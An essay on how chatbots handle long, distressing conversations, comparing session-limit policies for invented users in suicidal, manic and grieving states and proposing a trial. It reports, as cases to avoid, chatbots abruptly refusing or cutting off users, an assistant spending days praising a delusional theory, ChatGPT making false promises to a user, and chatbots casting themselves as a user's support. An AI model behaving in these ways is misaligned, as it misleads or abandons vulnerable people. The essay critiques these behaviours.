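*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviews nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which found less suicidal distress after the call. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* rates the research as low in quality, and half of the studies it covers measured only immediate effects. Morrin and colleagues infer that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt both crisis de-escalation and aftercare. This is plausible, but researchers can't test it by randomly disconnecting suicidal callers.

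#### Refusals in chat

Some chatbot users describe refusals much as patients describe being dropped. One man told Tang and colleagues that he felt he was "losing a friend" when ChatGPT wouldn't continue. He later decided that it had been right to tell him to seek help. Seeking help was easier for him than for many people because he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. In a survey, 53 users and mental health professionals rated refusals in realistic scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.49 for effects in the first few hours and 4.07, roughly neutral, for longer-term effects.

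Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the damage from a sudden safety cut-off "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They present it as an idea to test, based on theories of attachment and therapy and on reports from individual users.

#### Why this doesn't make continuing safe

All of this is a good reason to avoid abrupt cut-offs, particularly as a chatbot can easily give notice. But the evidence mostly compares bad endings with better ones, while the choice in a long chat is often whether to end it at all. A patient who drops out loses a treatment that helps many people, but a user whose chatbot has been feeding a delusion may lose something harmful. Morrin and colleagues caution, "None of this proves that any specific chatbot rule is harmful".

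### Four policies and three users

A company could set no limit on session length, set a fixed cap such as two hours, or end a session only when software detects warning signs in the conversation. It could also restructure the session, so that the assistant redirects the conversation and works towards a planned close, but keeps talking if the person isn't safe.

Three invented users serve as test cases for these policies. Nadia is alone at 3 a.m. and has just said that she wants to die. Owen hasn't slept for two nights and is increasingly sure that he has found a flaw in physics that governments are hiding. Ruth's husband died last month, and after two hours of talking about him she is calmer than when she began.

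| Policy | Nadia | Owen | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Has company, but may never reach a person | Loses more sleep as the belief grows | Can stop when she is ready |
| Fixed cap | May be alone at the worst moment | May sleep, or may open another app | Loses a conversation that is helping |
| Limit triggered by signs | Loses the chat because she was honest | Stops, if the software notices in time | May lose the chat to a false alarm |
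| Restructuring | Keeps company while she reaches someone | Stops work on the theory but can still talk | Gets a gentle offer to finish |

#### Nadia

Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days, sometimes questioning them every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average, so a two-hour cap could easily cut Nadia off in the middle of one. Night is a bad time for that to happen, because *Suicidality and mood* reports that thoughts of self-harm and low mood are strongest late at night and in the early morning.

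Keeping Nadia company until the worst has passed could therefore help, provided the replies are safe. But one to three hours is an average, and people varied widely, so the assistant can't assume she is safe at 6 a.m. Suicidal intent also tended to pass sooner than the desire to die. Her current intent would help predict her intent for two or three hours, while her current desire to die would help predict that desire for about 20, so she needs contact with someone the next day even if she feels better by morning.

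Limiting a session in response to signs is the worst policy for Nadia if the sign is something she disclosed, because she might reasonably conclude that she should say less next time.

#### Owen

Owen has the most to gain from a limit, since each extra hour keeps him from sleeping and gives the belief more time to grow. But he could take an abrupt ending as proof that someone wants to silence him. The assistant could instead stop writing code, proofs or letters to governments about the theory, say plainly that it doesn't believe the discovery is real, and keep talking with him about sleep, food and who could be with him. It should also urge him to see a doctor that day, because two nights without sleep and a growing grandiose belief may be signs of mania.

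If the assistant has spent days praising Owen's theory, the same thread is a poor place to change course. A fresh context might work better, with a short factual note saying that Owen has not slept and believes he has made a discovery. The note should not present the discovery as true. If he keeps trying to restart the work, a firm limit on long sessions for the night would be easier to justify than it is for Nadia, but he should still be able to reach crisis help through the app.

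#### Ruth

The assistant doesn't need to end Ruth's session. A disabled woman in Tang's study, who had turned to ChatGPT for personal conversations after a parent's death, said that losing it would leave her "more alone and more sad". Software might also misread a sentence such as "I just want to be with him" as a suicide threat, when one gentle question would clear it up. The assistant could mention the time and ask whether Ruth would like to stop there or talk a little longer. If Ruth returned for hours every night and stopped seeing her friends, the assistant would have more reason to restructure the sessions.

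Restructuring is the best default for all three, although the case for it rests more on reasoning than on trials. A fixed cap is the hardest policy to defend when the user is in crisis.

### Autonomy, false alarms, privacy and money

Adults are generally free to stay up late and talk about whatever they like, and being sad doesn't take that freedom away. Policies that people choose beforehand respect this freedom most. *Can't Stop* (2026) describes "timeboxing", in which people set their own time limit instead of having an app shut them out. Someone with bipolar disorder could decide while well that the assistant should stop long projects after midnight. They might want to cancel the rule when manic, so they would also need to decide in advance how hard it should be to cancel.

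Any policy that depends on warning signs will produce false alarms, which will far outnumber the real cases if software checks everyone. Checking only very long sessions could reduce the proportion of false alarms. Suppose that 5% of those sessions involved psychosis or mania, and that the software caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. In every 1,000 long sessions, it would flag 45 correctly and about 10 by mistake. The 5% is invented, and only developers have the data to replace it with a real figure.

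The advantage of a fixed cap is that it only requires tracking time. The other limits require software to assess a person's state of mind, and restructuring may require it to keep notes. One man in Tang's study felt watched after ChatGPT mistook a remark about ageing for a request for medical advice. A company could reduce the intrusion by keeping notes briefly, letting users see and correct them, and never using them for advertising. Contacting a relative or the police is much more intrusive, and people should know beforehand when it could happen.

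Companies also have a financial interest in how long sessions last. Michigan Public's *Inside the TikTok documents* (2024) quotes a project manager saying of the app's time-limit tool, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The manager said the aim was to improve public trust through media coverage. A chatbot company may want users to stay for similar reasons, but long conversations are expensive to run, so a company that charges a flat monthly fee may also save money by ending them. A cap can also help sell more use, as it did when Brooks needed more than the free version of ChatGPT allowed. An outside body should therefore check whether any policy improves wellbeing, regardless of how it affects the company's income.

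### A restructured session, step by step

Each step below has some basis in therapy or crisis work, but much of that evidence is correlational, and the whole sequence is untested in chat.

| Step | Basis in therapy or crisis work | Evidence in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the length and the person's state | Therapists reassess risk during treatment | Models often recognise distress; untested as a cue to wind down |
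| Summarise | Therapists often review the work before an ending | Tested for carrying information between chats, not for closing one |
| Check safety | A standard part of crisis work | Models often ask; effect on users unknown |
| Agree one next step | Working together on the problem goes with better crisis calls | Some support outside crises |
| Link to a person | Many callers say follow-up calls helped | Models suggest help; few ask what stands in the way |
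| Close | Planned endings go with better outcomes | Untested |
| Allow return | Many therapists let former patients come back | Untested; could encourage dependence |

Suppose Nadia starts talking to an assistant at half past eleven at night about a row with her partner. By three she has sent more than 100 messages, and her replies have become short and hopeless. The assistant might write, "We've been talking for three and a half hours, and you sound more worn out than when we started. I'm not going to disappear, but I'd like us to work out what happens for the rest of tonight."

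Normally the assistant would then summarise, but Nadia has said that she wants to die, so it keeps the session open and asks directly whether she is thinking of killing herself. A professional in Tang's study said that clinicians then ask whether the person has a plan and the means to carry it out, and how strongly they intend to act. If Nadia might act soon, the assistant urges her to call emergency services and to get away from anything she could use to hurt herself.

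Suppose instead that she has no plan and doesn't think she will act tonight. The assistant gives a summary she can correct: "You and Sam argued, he left, and since about one you've been thinking that everyone would be better off without you. Have I got that right?" The summary should include what she said, not the assistant's theories about her relationship. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a fitness coaching chatbot that kept dated, bullet-point summaries of earlier sessions, partly to avoid the problems of a long context. With a similar note, the assistant could know tomorrow what happened tonight without rereading 100 messages of despair.

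Next, the model and the user agree on one thing to do, because a list of ten coping techniques is not much use to an exhausted person. There is some evidence that a short, structured conversation can help, though it comes from people going through breakups rather than suicidal crises. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial which found that a week after one session with a chatbot, distress had fallen more than after an assessment alone. An exploratory survey after a month found a smaller advantage.

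The obvious step for Nadia is to contact her sister, who lives nearby, but she refuses because she doesn't want to wake her. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports accounts from 53 people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, and fear of burdening others was one of their main reasons for turning to it.

Current chatbots handle such refusals poorly. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), a scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts to 17 chatbots and then turned down help up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, but Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer one stopped sooner. Only 2% of the replies that urged the user to get help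 asked what was keeping them from getting it. The chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support.

Nepal and colleagues don't know how persistent a chatbot should be, but repeating the same phone number ten times is probably the wrong approach. The assistant could ask Nadia what she thinks her sister would want, and offer to help write a two-line text. A professional in Tang's study suggested asking which of two crisis services a person would be more likely to use, so that they still have a choice. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear a visit from the police, and the assistant should take that fear seriously instead of promising that the police can't come. It must never claim to have alerted anyone if it hasn't. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their features, which would help prevent false promises like the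 ones ChatGPT made to Brooks.

Nadia sends the text, and her sister replies that she is on her way. The assistant says it will keep talking until her sister arrives and then stop for the night. Nadia then knows in advance when the conversation will end, and that it isn't ending because she said something wrong. If nobody had answered, the assistant would have kept her company and helped her try another person or service, however late it was.

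Finally, it tells her that she can return: "If the thoughts get stronger, call the crisis line or come back here, and tell me first whether you're safe." In one study in Rabinowitz's review, up to 78% of therapists had an open-door policy. A chatbot's invitation should be plain. Ni and Yang's proposed script ends by telling users that they can "keep building on what's working" when they come back, which could comfort someone but could also make another long night of conversation more likely.

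### A trial of the four policies

Morrin and colleagues call for supervised experiments on different ways of ending chats. One trial could recruit adults who often have long emotional conversations with an assistant and agree to share data on their sleep and their use of all chatbots. It would begin with people at low risk and later include patients whose clinicians are involved.

Each participant would use the same model as usual until a session first reached 90 minutes within any three hours. Software would then randomly assign them to one of the four policies for the next four weeks. With no limit, the session would continue. The fixed cap would end it after another 30 minutes, with a short notice. The triggered limit would end it only if warning signs appeared. In the restructuring group, the assistant would begin the steps above.

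Randomising people at 90 minutes rather than when they join makes the trial far smaller. Suppose a policy reduces distress by 0.3 standard deviations among people who have long sessions, but only a tenth of those who join ever have one. Averaged over everyone who joins, the effect would shrink to 0.03, and the trial would need about 100 times as many people. With randomisation at 90 minutes, about 233 people per group, or 930 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between restructuring and any one of the other policies, after allowing for three comparisons. However, people in the trial wouldn't know about a cap from the start, as they would in a real product, and knowing might change how they use their time.

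The main outcome would be distress the following evening, after the first long session. Researchers would also record sleep that night, contact with other people, how participants felt about the ending, and whether they contacted the person or service they had agreed on. Over the four weeks, researchers would track loneliness and total chatbot use, including on other apps. They would need to follow up with people who quit in anger at a cap, since excluding them from the results would make the cap look better than it was.

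In every group, anyone who disclosed an intention to kill themselves would leave their assigned policy and be connected to an on-call clinician. The trial therefore couldn't show what a cut-off does to someone like Nadia, and it would be far too small to compare suicide rates. Researchers would have to study those risks with simulated users, clinicians playing patients, and health records.

If the fixed cap worked as well as restructuring, a company would have good reason to prefer it for people at low risk, because it is cheaper and doesn't require software to judge anyone's state of mind. If none of the limits improved people's sleep or reduced their distress compared with having no limit, it would be hard to justify imposing one on adults who hadn't asked for it.
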